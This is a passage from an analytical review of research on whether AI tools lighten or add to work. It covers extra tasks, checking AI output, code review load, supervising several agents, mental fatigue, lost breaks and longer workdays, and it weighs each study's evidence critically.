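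A backlog of ideas doesn't by itself make anyone's week longer, because nobody has to test every idea. But a group with 60 promising ideas waiting always has more to test, and it's easy to see why its members would spend a free afternoon on the next one. Someone also has to decide which five ideas to test, which is a new task.

The value of the backlog depends on the quality of the ideas. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine this, though he suspects many of the hypotheses are worth considering. About half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If AI mainly adds safe and slightly dull ideas, a longer backlog may add little value.

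Checking AI output takes up part of the saved time as well. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. How scientists check depends on their field. A mathematician can read through a proof, but a biologist has to test a predicted protein function in a living system.

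### Much more code, slightly more software

Software development is the clearest example of extra tasks piling up in one part of a job, because programmers leave a record of each step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who were secretly using AI too.

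Among developers who used every kind of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, lines of code increased about 17-fold and commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, but the number of releases, or versions ready for users, rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps people still do themselves, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for release. AI speeds up writing code, but the code then has to wait for someone to complete those steps. In the four large app stores the economists examined, the number of new apps generally increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

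The study measured output rather than hours, so it can't show whether the developers worked longer. Its results show that any estimate of the rebound depends on what counts as a task. If a developer's hours stayed the same, the time per commit fell by 64%, but the time per release by only 23%. A manager who counts commits would conclude that the team can handle almost three times as much work, while one who counts releases would expect 30% more. The release figure is probably closer to what customers notice.

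Pull requests, which colleagues usually have to review, rose to 2.5 times their earlier number. If each review still took as long, a team that used to spend ten hours a week on reviews would now need 25. In practice, some teams will review less carefully or let AI do part of the work. But engineers at the company the Berkeley researchers studied probably had a similar problem, since they had to fix their colleagues' AI-written code.

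The GitHub records do not show who asked for the additional code. Some developers may have started projects they had put off for years, while others may have had managers who wanted more features. The findings also matter for companies that leave positions empty. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood presents smaller teams as an obvious first step for companies whose developers use AI. Demirer recommends that companies then put more resources into the late stages, where work gets stuck. A company that only shrank its teams would have fewer people to review more than twice as many changes.

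### The workforce surveys of autumn 2026

Two surveys from the autumn covered employees more broadly. Each is a company's own research, which the company appears to have funded. Both companies sell something that could help with the problems they found.

Human Resources Director's *Is AI making employees' workloads heavier?* (2026) covers findings that the consulting firm Korn Ferry published in September. In those findings, 52% of employees said that AI tools had increased the number of tasks expected in their role, while 63% said that AI made them more efficient. In addition, 62% said that their workload had increased significantly over the past two years, but that figure covers increases for any reason, so it is weak evidence about AI.

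The word "expected" makes the 52% the most direct evidence in these surveys that employers ask for more. But expectations can come from clients and colleagues as well as managers, and an employee who began doing extra tasks voluntarily might now describe them as expected. The question also doesn't measure how many tasks were added, so someone with one more report to write each month could answer yes.

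Korn Ferry argues that when a departing employee isn't replaced, AI can take over only part of the work and the rest goes to the people who stay. In its survey, 61% felt that they were doing the work of more than one role. That fits the argument, but a designer who has taken up coding out of curiosity could give the same answer. According to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, cited by Human Resources Director, AI has been the most-cited reason for layoffs since January 2026. Employers report these reasons themselves, and they may prefer to cite AI rather than falling sales because it sounds better to investors. Korn Ferry could test its argument by comparing employees whose teams had shrunk with those whose teams had not.

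Jabra, which makes headsets and video-conferencing equipment, surveyed more than 6,000 knowledge workers. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 85% did more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, and that 35% said some part of their work had shrunk. The survey asked about several types of work, so a person who moved one hour from routine tasks to planning would count towards the 85% even if their total work hadn't grown.

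At least half of the respondents must have reported more work in some area and less in none, because 85% reported an increase and only 35% reported a decrease. Either their weeks got longer, they fitted more into the same hours, or they remembered the additions better than the things they had stopped doing, since people tend to notice a new weekly meeting more than the end of an old one.

Jabra's report attributes the growth to AI and describes the time it frees as "reinvested" in more decisions and responsibilities. But the survey asked what had changed over a year, and much of that could have had causes other than AI. The closest it comes to a comparison is on collaboration, where 64% of frequent AI users worked more with colleagues than a year before, against 25% of less frequent users. Frequent users may have jobs that were becoming more collaborative anyway, and Jabra has reason to welcome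 the result because it sells meeting equipment.

"Reinvested" also suggests that employees decided how to use the time. Neither survey, as reported, separates work that people chose from work they were given. A good start would have been to ask respondents whether their most recent extra task was their own idea, a manager's request or work left by a departing colleague.

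## Checking AI output and supervising several agents

The analyst who wrote 20 reports a week needed 24 minutes to check each one. If she had needed an hour, the AI tool would have saved her no time. Checking can therefore use up all the time a tool saves, even if no one takes on extra tasks.

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this time in *The Work AI Index 2026*, a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. On average, workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the report calls "botsitting". Hinds heads the Work AI Institute, which belongs to Glean, a company that sells workplace AI software. Most of her co-authors work at universities, and one of them is Ranganathan of the Berkeley study.

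### One task from start to finish

Suppose a purchasing officer has to recommend one of three suppliers and asks an AI tool to compare their offers. She first has to explain which version of each offer is current and that one supplier delivered late twice last year. Workers in the survey spend 2.3 hours a week supplying context like this. Pasting in every document may not help. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* points out that a tool may give a less focused answer if it can't identify the relevant material.

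Then she waits, perhaps a minute for a chatbot or an hour for an agent. The survey has no category for waiting, perhaps because few people do nothing while they wait. She will probably start another task, and later she'll have to remember where she was in this one.

When the comparison arrives, she reads it and checks the prices against the original offers. She notices that the tool has compared one price that includes tax with two that don't. Workers spend another 2.2 hours a week supervising AI output.

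She could correct the price herself, but the recommendation depends on it, so she asks for a new version. That version may fix the price but also change a paragraph that was right, so she has to read everything again. Workers spend 1.7 hours a week on this kind of debugging. They said 36% of their AI sessions fail and need a restart or substantial rework. If every attempt had the same 36% chance of failing, a task would take about 1.6 attempts on average.

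Debugging also seems to be the most tiring step. According to Glean, workers are 40% more likely to feel worn out by AI for every additional 10% of their AI time they spend debugging. Hinds and colleagues put the equivalent figure for supplying context at 25%.

Finally, the officer copies the result into the company's purchasing system, which requires the same information in a different order. In the survey, cleaning up and switching between tools take only 0.2 hours (12 minutes) a week. That seems low, since 60% of workers said they run the same prompt through several tools when the first answer isn't good enough. They may have counted most of that time as debugging.

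### How far to trust the 6.4 hours

Respondents estimated these hours from memory, and few people could say reliably whether they spent 1.7 or 2.3 hours on debugging last week. The sample also leans towards senior staff, technology companies and people who use AI a lot. The 6.4 hours are 37% of the time workers spend with AI, which implies about 17 hours a week, far more than many office workers spend.

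The same workers said that AI automation saves them about 11 hours a week. Glean concludes that more than half of this time is lost to botsitting. That is correct only if respondents didn't subtract the time they spend checking AI output when they estimated their savings. If they did, the 11 hours already exclude that time, and Glean has subtracted it twice.

Time spent on checking isn't necessarily wasted. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for low achievers. The report blames much of the extra work on AI tools that lack context about the company using them. Glean has a commercial interest in this explanation, since its *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) advertises software that connects AI to a company's own data.

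Hinds and colleagues report that frequent botsitters, who spend at least 40% of their AI time botsitting, are 73% more likely to be looking for another job. The report uses odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, so this probably means 73% higher odds. On that reading, if 25 in 100 other workers were job-hunting, about 37 in 100 frequent botsitters would be, which is just under 50% more.

Layoffs, rather than checking AI output, may be what makes these workers want to leave. At organizations without recent layoffs, 19% of workers were job-hunting and botsitting took up 35% of AI time. At organizations that had cited AI as a reason for layoffs, 62% were job-hunting and botsitting took up 45% of AI time. Layoffs could easily increase both by frightening the people who remain and leaving them with more work. The researchers adjusted for role, industry, amount of AI use and other factors, but they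 don't list layoffs among them.

### Why fluent text is hard to check

Most people read faster than they write, but checking AI text takes extra effort because it lacks some of the warning signs that readers rely on. A colleague's hasty draft often has typos and clumsy sentences, which prompt readers to slow down and look for other errors. Researchers call these "disfluency cues". An invented figure in AI text can read as smoothly as a correct one, so a careful reader has to be equally suspicious of every sentence.

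The checker also hasn't done the reasoning. If the purchasing officer compares the offers by hand, she knows afterwards which price she had to guess and which delivery date she looked up twice. With AI, she gets the conclusion without going through the steps, and she would have to repeat many of them to be sure of it. Omissions are especially hard to spot, because a summary of a 40-page contract can be accurate in every line and still leave out the penalty clause.

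Asking the tool to explain its answer may not solve this. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the risks of working with AI, describes how detailed explanations can overload people's working memory and encourage them to just trust the system. The review calls the strain of constant checking "verification fatigue". For software work, *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) points to the many small decisions in each task, since engineers must choose between several solutions that all look correct at first.

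As tools make fewer mistakes, checking their output becomes less rewarding. If each check takes ten minutes and one output in five contains a serious mistake, the checker finds a mistake every 50 minutes on average. If only one output in 50 contains one, finding it takes more than eight hours on average. Pilots and control-room operators also watch a system less closely when it almost always works, a problem known as automation complacency.

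Checking less can be sensible. If a missed mistake takes three hours to repair, a ten-minute check saves an average of 36 minutes of repair time when one output in five is wrong, but less than four minutes when one in 50 is wrong. When the stakes are higher, checking can be worthwhile even if mistakes are rare. Hinds and colleagues mention a 2025 lawsuit involving Walmart in which the plaintiffs' lawyers cited eight court cases that an AI tool had made up. Presumably, everyone on the team assumed that someone else had checked them.

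In the survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work they couldn't explain if asked. The report's headline figure for careless use, 69%, also counts people who used a tool their employer hadn't approved. That may break the rules, but it doesn't show that they failed to check their work.

### Workslop

If the author doesn't check an AI-generated document, the recipient may have to. In 2025, researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, an online coaching platform, gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (quoted in MacLellan, 2025). They said workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver" (quoted in Gizmodo).

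BetterUp says the findings come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. Particle.news' *‘Workslop’ Emerges as a Key Drag on Workplace AI, New Research Finds* reports that 40% had received workslop in the past month, mostly from colleagues at their own level. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case.

Suppose a project manager saves an hour by having AI write a plan and sending it out unread. If one colleague then needs an hour and 56 minutes to work out what it means and fix it, the company has lost 56 minutes. If three colleagues each spend that long on it, the loss is almost five hours.

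Particle.news also puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, and at more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. These figures are inconsistent, because $186 a month for 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year. They roughly match if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop.

The survey relied on recipients to judge whether a document was bad and whether AI had written it, and both are easier to believe about a colleague they already dislike. The published figures also don't show how much time people spent fixing colleagues' confusing memos before 2022. BetterUp sells a platform that it says turns AI investments into better performance, so it benefits when employers worry about workslop.

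Still, the shift in effort is plausible, and it matches what engineers at the Berkeley company said about having to repair their colleagues' code. This shift can also damage working relationships. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* reports that people who received workslop considered the senders less creative, capable and reliable than before.

### A company that ordered twice the output

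Code review is one of the few kinds of checking that leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to study a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. Productivity meant the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the shared code each month.

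The researchers analysed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

AI may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. The rest of the doubling took place across the company, so the comparison can't show how much of it AI caused.

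The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure counts a bad change only if someone notices the problem and reverses the change, so it misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain later.

#### What happened to the reviewers

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The following table applies the human review rates to 100 pull requests from early 2025 and to the corresponding 310 from the later period.

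| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment, or otherwise reviewed silently | 50 | 146 |
| Without any human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewed roughly 60% more on average. He and colleagues report a doubling, which is higher because it includes pull requests that no human reviewed. Reviewers also had more to read per pull request, since the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

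The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. The records don't show whether a reviewer spent half an hour reading carefully before approving or only glanced at the title, so they can't show how many hours reviewers worked. Still, it seems unlikely that people read twice as many changes just as carefully and had nothing to say about the additional ones.

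Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision than comparable unlabelled ones, and they received about 9% more human comments. The review time is elapsed time, much of which may have been spent in a queue.

Longer hours explain only a small part of the increase in output. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He et al. estimate that the extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The company coped mainly by letting AI do much of the reviewing. If it had required thorough human review of every change, its reviewers would have had far more work, or the company could not have met its target.

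#### Review at other companies

This company paid for unlimited AI use and had an unusually explicit target, so the changes may be larger than elsewhere. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers at a large multinational described similar problems, including fatigue and reviews that were shallow or skipped. They also said AI review improved quality and speed, for example by helping them understand a change and decide which parts needed their attention. The software company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

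*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Coding agents were not in use then, so they can't explain all of the difference between fleet operators and other contributors.

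### Supervising several agents

An agent takes actions as well as writing drafts, so its mistakes can reach other people before anyone checks them. Hinds and colleagues describe a consultant who spent the rest of the day apologizing after his scheduling agent sent three duplicate invitations to an important client.

Agents also work for long enough that their users start something else, often another agent. Some employees at the Berkeley company ran several sessions at once, which developers call parallel AI coding. *ParallelPilot* (2026) included a study of 14 developers who regularly work this way. They reported having to coordinate the sessions as well as monitor each one.

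Time spent switching between agents limits how many a person can supervise. Suppose each agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention. In theory, one person could keep six agents busy. If she also needs two minutes each time to remember what that agent was doing, the limit drops to four, and she has two free minutes in every 26.

#### Attention residue

Those two minutes may be an underestimate. *Interruption science as a research field*, a review of studies on interruptions, cites estimates that they take up 5% to 28% of people's working time. Some studies found that people take up to 25 minutes to return to the original activity, and never return to about a quarter of interrupted activities. The wide range of estimates suggests that the time lost depends a lot on the job and on what researchers count as an interruption.

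Even after people switch tasks, part of their attention may stay on the previous one, leaving less for the new one. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, studied this in two experiments and called it "attention residue". Performance suffers most when the new task is demanding.

Leroy found that people who finished the first task under some time pressure were better able to stop thinking about it and did better on the next task. Finishing without time pressure was not enough. A deadline may help by forcing people to settle on an answer and stop considering alternatives.

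Leroy's *Attention Residue* explains that the problem easily arises when people leave tasks unfinished, get interrupted or expect to have to rush later. Someone who supervises agents leaves a task unfinished every time she switches to another, and the agents' questions interrupt whatever she is doing. AI also makes it easy to reopen a finished task, because one more prompt might always improve the result. The paper's experiments predate AI agents by many years, so applying them here is an inference, but it fits the complaints of people who use agents.

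One of those people is Francesco Bonacci, a software engineer and founder. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him on "vibe coding paralysis". Bonacci describes a cycle in which people use AI more because it can do more, their attention fragments, and they finish less.

Better software can make switching between sessions easier. Test users of ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising coding sessions, said it helped them plan and pick up where they had left off. They also comfortably supervised more sessions at once. However, the rebound effect could return if people use all the attention they save to supervise more agents.

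### The "brain fry" study

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies about the mental effects of AI. Most of the researchers work at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity".

Among workers who use AI, 14% reported "brain fry." According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), respondents heard the definition and then answered whether they had *ever* experienced it. Someone who had experienced it only once, in 2024, could answer yes, so the 14% doesn't show how many workers have it now or how often it happens. The question also included AI as the cause, so respondents had to decide whether they were tired because of AI or something else.

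HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* lists the rates by occupation. Marketing had the highest, at 25.9%, followed by human resources at 19.3%. The rate was 17.8% in software development and engineering and 5.6% in legal work. The twelve occupational groups averaged at most 124 people each, so the exact order is uncertain, but the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to programmers.

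Overseeing AI closely was the most tiring way to use it. Workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Rogelberg. A senior engineering manager who used one tool to help with technical decisions and another to produce drafts and summaries told the researchers that double-checking everything had left their mind "crowded".

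Workers with brain fry also reported making minor errors 11% more often and major errors 39% more often. Among them, 34% intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of other AI users. If brain fry caused the whole difference, it would be the reason about 1.3 in every 100 AI users want to leave. But employers could also be a cause. HCAMag reports that mental fatigue was higher among people who expected their employer to demand more work because of AI, and such an employer might drive people away even without the tools.

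#### Three tools or three agents

People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but reported productivity fell sharply among those who used four or more. Rogelberg describes these as *tools*, while HCAMag quotes the researchers on three *agents* used at the same time. Someone might use five tools in a week without ever supervising two at once, so a company that wanted to set a limit would need to know whether the problem comes from the number of tools or from using several at the same time.

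The study also doesn't show that using a fourth tool makes people less productive. People may try a fourth because the first three don't work well for their jobs. Productivity was also self-reported, so tired workers may have underestimated theirs.

#### Less burnout from handing over routine tasks

The survey also found that workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, The Decoder reports, but this did not necessarily reduce their mental fatigue. The researchers, quoted by ITPro, explain that burnout questionnaires focus on physical and emotional distress, while mental fatigue comes from overusing attention and working memory.

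AI could reduce burnout and increase brain fry in the same person. A payroll clerk who uses AI for the dull task of copying figures may dread work less. But if she spends the time she saves checking an agent's output, she could still have a headache by late afternoon.

The 15% is a self-reported difference between workers at one point in time. People who are less burnt out may have more energy to set up AI for their routine tasks. They may also have managers who let them decide which tasks to hand over, and that choice could protect them from burnout even if the AI did very little.

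## Lost breaks and the length of the working day

A tiring afternoon of checking AI output does less harm if the person can rest afterwards. According to the August reports, AI tools also reduce that rest, because people send prompts during their breaks and work longer days. The claim about breaks and the claim about longer days need different evidence.

### What breaks do

According to the effort-recovery model, a common theory of recovery, a break helps only if it doesn't make the same kind of demands as the work. A programmer who spends lunch reading about a software bug is still using the concentration she needs that afternoon, while a walk would let her rest it.

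The same applies to evenings. Psychologists use "detachment" to mean mentally leaving work behind. Someone who goes home at five but keeps wondering whether an AI agent has finished its task has not detached.

*Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* summarizes several studies of breaks in real jobs. Administrative employees felt less tired and more energetic in the hour after a short break they had chosen to take. In a randomized trial, surgeons who paused several times during a three-hour operation were less tired afterwards than surgeons who worked straight through.

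*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) pools experiments on micro-breaks, defined as pauses of up to ten minutes. It includes 22 samples with 2,335 participants in total. Each effect size in the table is the difference between the average scores of the break group and the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

| Outcome | Effect size | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
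|---|---|---|---|
| More vigour | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.55 | 913 |
| Less fatigue | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.50 | 803 |
| Better performance | 0.16 | −0.04 to 0.37 | 1,132 |

An effect of 0.36 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who took a micro-break felt more vigorous than about 64% of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50%. The effect on performance could be zero.

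Performance improved more after longer breaks, but micro-breaks didn't measurably improve it after demanding mental tasks, such as memory tests. Albulescu and colleagues suggest that people may need more than ten minutes to recover from such tasks, which would include a lot of AI supervision. The length of the break made no measurable difference to vigour or fatigue.

Participants rated their own vigour and fatigue, and they knew whether they'd had a break. About half the samples were students, and the researchers judged only four of the 22 studies to be at low risk of bias. In 12 of the studies, the comparison group also had some kind of break, so the pooled figures partly compare one kind of break with another.

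### A prompt at lunch

Almost all the breaks in these experiments had nothing to do with work, so the pooled results can't show what happens when people send prompts while they eat, as some employees at the Berkeley company did. Albulescu and colleagues cite earlier research that links work-related activities during breaks to lower well-being, worse sleep and worse moods. But people who are already stressed may be more likely to work during their breaks.

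If an employee sends prompts 7, 15 and 23 minutes into a 30-minute lunch break, and each takes her a minute, she works for three minutes. She still has 27 minutes free, but never more than seven at a time.

Seven minutes could relieve some fatigue if she stops thinking about work, but that is difficult while she is waiting for an answer. Leroy's experiments on attention residue suggest that part of her attention would stay on the unfinished task, and the effort-recovery model predicts little recovery while it does. Three minutes is also less than 1% of an eight-hour day, so a study of working hours would almost certainly miss the change.

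Some workers say they use AI to take more time off. In a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers by Zoom and the polling firm Morning Consult, 76% of those who used AI said they saved at least 30 minutes a day (Royle, 2026). Royle writes in Fortune that most step away from their desks, for example to exercise or run errands, instead of taking on more tasks. But in the Danish survey, few of the workers who saved time used it for breaks.

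Zoom sells AI features with its meeting software, so it benefits if people associate AI with free time. But the result doesn't contradict what Ye saw at the Berkeley company, because the same person could go to the gym at three o'clock and send prompts over lunch.

### Why a longer span can mean the same hours

An evening prompt has the opposite effect on the records. Suppose the same employee works from 9:00 to 17:30 with half an hour for lunch. One day she sends her three prompts at lunch and a fourth at 21:00, which also takes a minute.

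| Measure | Usual day | Day with four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time worked | 8 h | 8 h 4 min |
| Contracted hours | 8 h | 8 h |
| Workday span | 8 h 30 min | 12 h 1 min |
| Longest pause at lunch | 30 min | 7 min |

A single minute of work adds three and a half hours to her workday span, measured from first to last activity. The lunch prompts don't change the span, although she may lose more rest to them. A long span can also go with a better day, for example when a father stops work at three to pick up his children and finishes after dinner.

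A long span can still be a problem. If the employee sends a prompt at nine every evening, she may never fully detach from work, even though the prompt adds little to her working time.

### ActivTrak's computer records

The 90-minute figure in the November headlines comes from ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring what employees do on their computers and tools for measuring how AI affects productivity. On 29 October 2026 it published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, its analysis of the 9,140 office workers, which covers April to September.

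Non-users' workdays spanned an average of 7.6 hours. The averages for different groups of AI users were 8.4 to 9.1 hours, or 48 to 90 minutes longer. According to Tech Times UK, ActivTrak counted people as heavy users if they spent more than 45 minutes a day with AI tools, in at least five sessions. Light users spent less than ten minutes.

Sugue's *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study* (2026) reports that ActivTrak compared heavy, regular, light and non-users of AI, not the same people before and after they started using it. The article's headline nonetheless presents AI as the cause of longer workdays.

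The groups may therefore have differed from the start, which researchers call selection. For example, a sales representative who visits customers all morning may not appear in the records until after lunch, and may also have less use for AI. Such differences would produce a gap between the groups even if AI had no effect on anyone's day.

#### Who had the longest days

The after-hours figures suggest that the heaviest users may not have the longest days. Tech Times UK reports that heavy users spent 32.3% of their workday outside scheduled hours, compared with 31.9% for non-users, and did 18 minutes more after-hours work. For non-users, 31.9% of 7.6 hours is about 2.4 hours. If heavy users had the 9.1-hour span, 32.3% of it would be about 2.9 hours, or about half an hour more. With a span of 8.4 hours, the difference would be about 17 minutes, much closer to the reported 18.

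If the percentages refer to the whole span, light or regular users have the 90-minute gap. That would be strange if AI lengthened the day, since heavy users should then have the longest days. This inference relies on rounded figures, and ActivTrak may have calculated the percentages from active time instead.

It's also odd that non-users would spend almost a third of such a short workday outside scheduled hours. Many employees' real hours probably differ from the schedules in the software, so "after hours" doesn't necessarily mean evenings.

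In the same analysis, heavy users switched between applications 1.1 times an hour and non-users 0.95 times, a difference of about one switch per working day. Uninterrupted focus sessions lasted 37.8 minutes for heavy users and 48.2 minutes for light users. This gap is larger but has the same selection problem, because people whose jobs involve many small tasks may find more uses for AI.

#### Other results from the same company

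*AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak's March report on 163,638 employees at 1,111 organizations, found that the average workday had shrunk by 2% while AI use surged. For an eight-hour day, that would be about ten minutes. The report also found that productive hours on Saturdays rose by 46%, which could be a large change or a few minutes per person, depending on how much people worked on Saturdays before.

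An undated post on ActivTrak's website with the heading "Deep integration drives shorter workdays" divides AI users into stages. Those who use AI to carry out tasks had an average workday span of 7 hours and 5 minutes, half an hour shorter than that of non-users in the October analysis.

These results can all be correct, because ActivTrak used different samples and different definitions of an AI user. The post also reports daily productive time, which is more useful than any of the spans. AI users had 6 hours and 34 minutes of it, against 6 hours and 17 minutes for non-users. This 17-minute difference is much smaller than the 48 to 90 minutes by which the spans differed, as one would expect if much of the extra span consisted of gaps.

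ActivTrak could probably settle the question of selection with its own data. In *ActivTrak CEO* (2026), chief executive Farris describes an analysis that tracked 120,620 employees over three quarters. Some of them must have started using AI during that time, so ActivTrak could compare their workdays before and after they started. Findings of either long or short workdays would help the company advertise its measurement tools, because both give employers a reason to check their own staff.

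### The same developers before and after

He and colleagues did follow the same people before and after they adopted AI. These were the developers whose company had told them to double their output. After adoption, the time between their first and last recorded event of the day grew by about 40 minutes, and they were active on about 0.6 weekend days a month, up from 0.3.

This comparison avoids much of the selection problem, but it overstates any change in hours. He and colleagues had only timestamps from code changes and reviews, and people who produce more code leave more timestamps.

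The effect can be large. If a developer works eight hours and produces *n* timestamps at random moments, the expected time between the first and the last is

8 × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) hours.

The recorded span averages 4.8 hours with four timestamps and 6.2 hours with eight. So a developer who doubles her output could appear to work almost an hour and a half longer without changing when she starts or stops. Real timestamps aren't random, but the example shows that higher output alone could easily add 40 minutes. ActivTrak's software should have less of this problem because it records computer activity in general, not just finished work.

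### Time diaries

Time diaries are the best evidence for longer hours, because they record what people did rather than when they used a computer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Time Use Survey, in which an interviewer asks one person per household to go through the previous day in 15-minute intervals. The main sample has 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector, so the 90-hour weeks at AI companies don't affect the results.

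The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so the economists measured each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how closely its tasks match what AI can do. Exposure is high for management analysts and low for dancers and barbers.

#### What happened after ChatGPT

Jiang and colleagues compared 2022 with 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, to see whether working time had changed more in occupations with higher exposure to generative AI. They adjusted for age, education and family situation, and for changes that affected a whole state or industry.

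The study ranked occupations from 1 to 100 by their exposure to AI. Weekly working time rose by 0.075 hours more for each additional percentile of exposure. The increase was therefore 3.75 hours (50 × 0.075) larger for an occupation at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th, or about 11% of the average 35.2-hour week. Leisure fell by about the same amount.

For a second analysis, which covered all 20 years, the economists used an OpenAI model to compare job descriptions with important AI patents. The same difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 hours when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. Most of those years came before AI chatbots, and the patents cover technologies such as handwriting recognition and video doorbells, so the figures are weak evidence about the tools that employees use now.

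The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, such as relaxing, socializing and travelling. Jiang and colleagues find this worrying because such activities tend to restore people better than television or video games do.

#### Why AI might lengthen the day

Jiang and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is that AI makes an hour of work more valuable. If AI lets a consultant produce twice as much in an extra hour, she and her employer both have more reason for her to work longer. Consistent with this, hours and wages were higher in occupations where AI mainly helps workers than in those where it replaces their tasks.

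AI can also make it easier to monitor employees. When office workers began working from home in 2020, hours increased more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring technology. Hours can increase this way even for employees who never use AI themselves, and better chatbots would not change that.

The third explanation is that working hours depend partly on how much employees gain from higher productivity. Those who gain a lot can take some of it as free time. Hours rose more where a few employers dominated the local job market, and where strong competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers. In both cases, workers are likely to keep little of the gain.

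The economists found no sign that people worked longer to cover for colleagues who had lost their jobs. Hours increased after ChatGPT's release only in occupations where the normal week had averaged less than 45 hours. This is evidence against the idea that already exhausted people are becoming more exhausted, at least outside the technology sector.

#### Is 3.75 hours plausible?

The estimate seems too large for the number of people who used AI in 2023. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 24% of US workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024. Suppose that in 2023 the share of users was 25 percentage points higher in an occupation at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. If only the users worked longer, each would have had to work 15 more hours a week.

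Employers could have raised their expectations for everyone, including people who didn't use AI, but they're unlikely to have done so on this scale within a year. It's more likely that something else also changed in 2023. Many of the exposed occupations are office jobs that people had done from home during the pandemic, and many employers were calling their staff back. The economists' adjustments remove lasting differences between occupations, but not a change that happened to affect the exposed ones at the same time.

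### The Copilot trial

A randomized trial avoids the selection problem. Microsoft ran one between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds generative AI to the company's email, meeting and document software. The trial lasted up to six months at each firm. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

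| Hours per week | Before the trial | Effect of getting Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.65 | −1.29 | −3.56 |
| Email outside normal hours | 2.19 | −0.30 | −0.83 |
| Meetings | 5.22 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Writing in Word | 1.63 | +0.11 (not significant) | +0.24 (not significant) |

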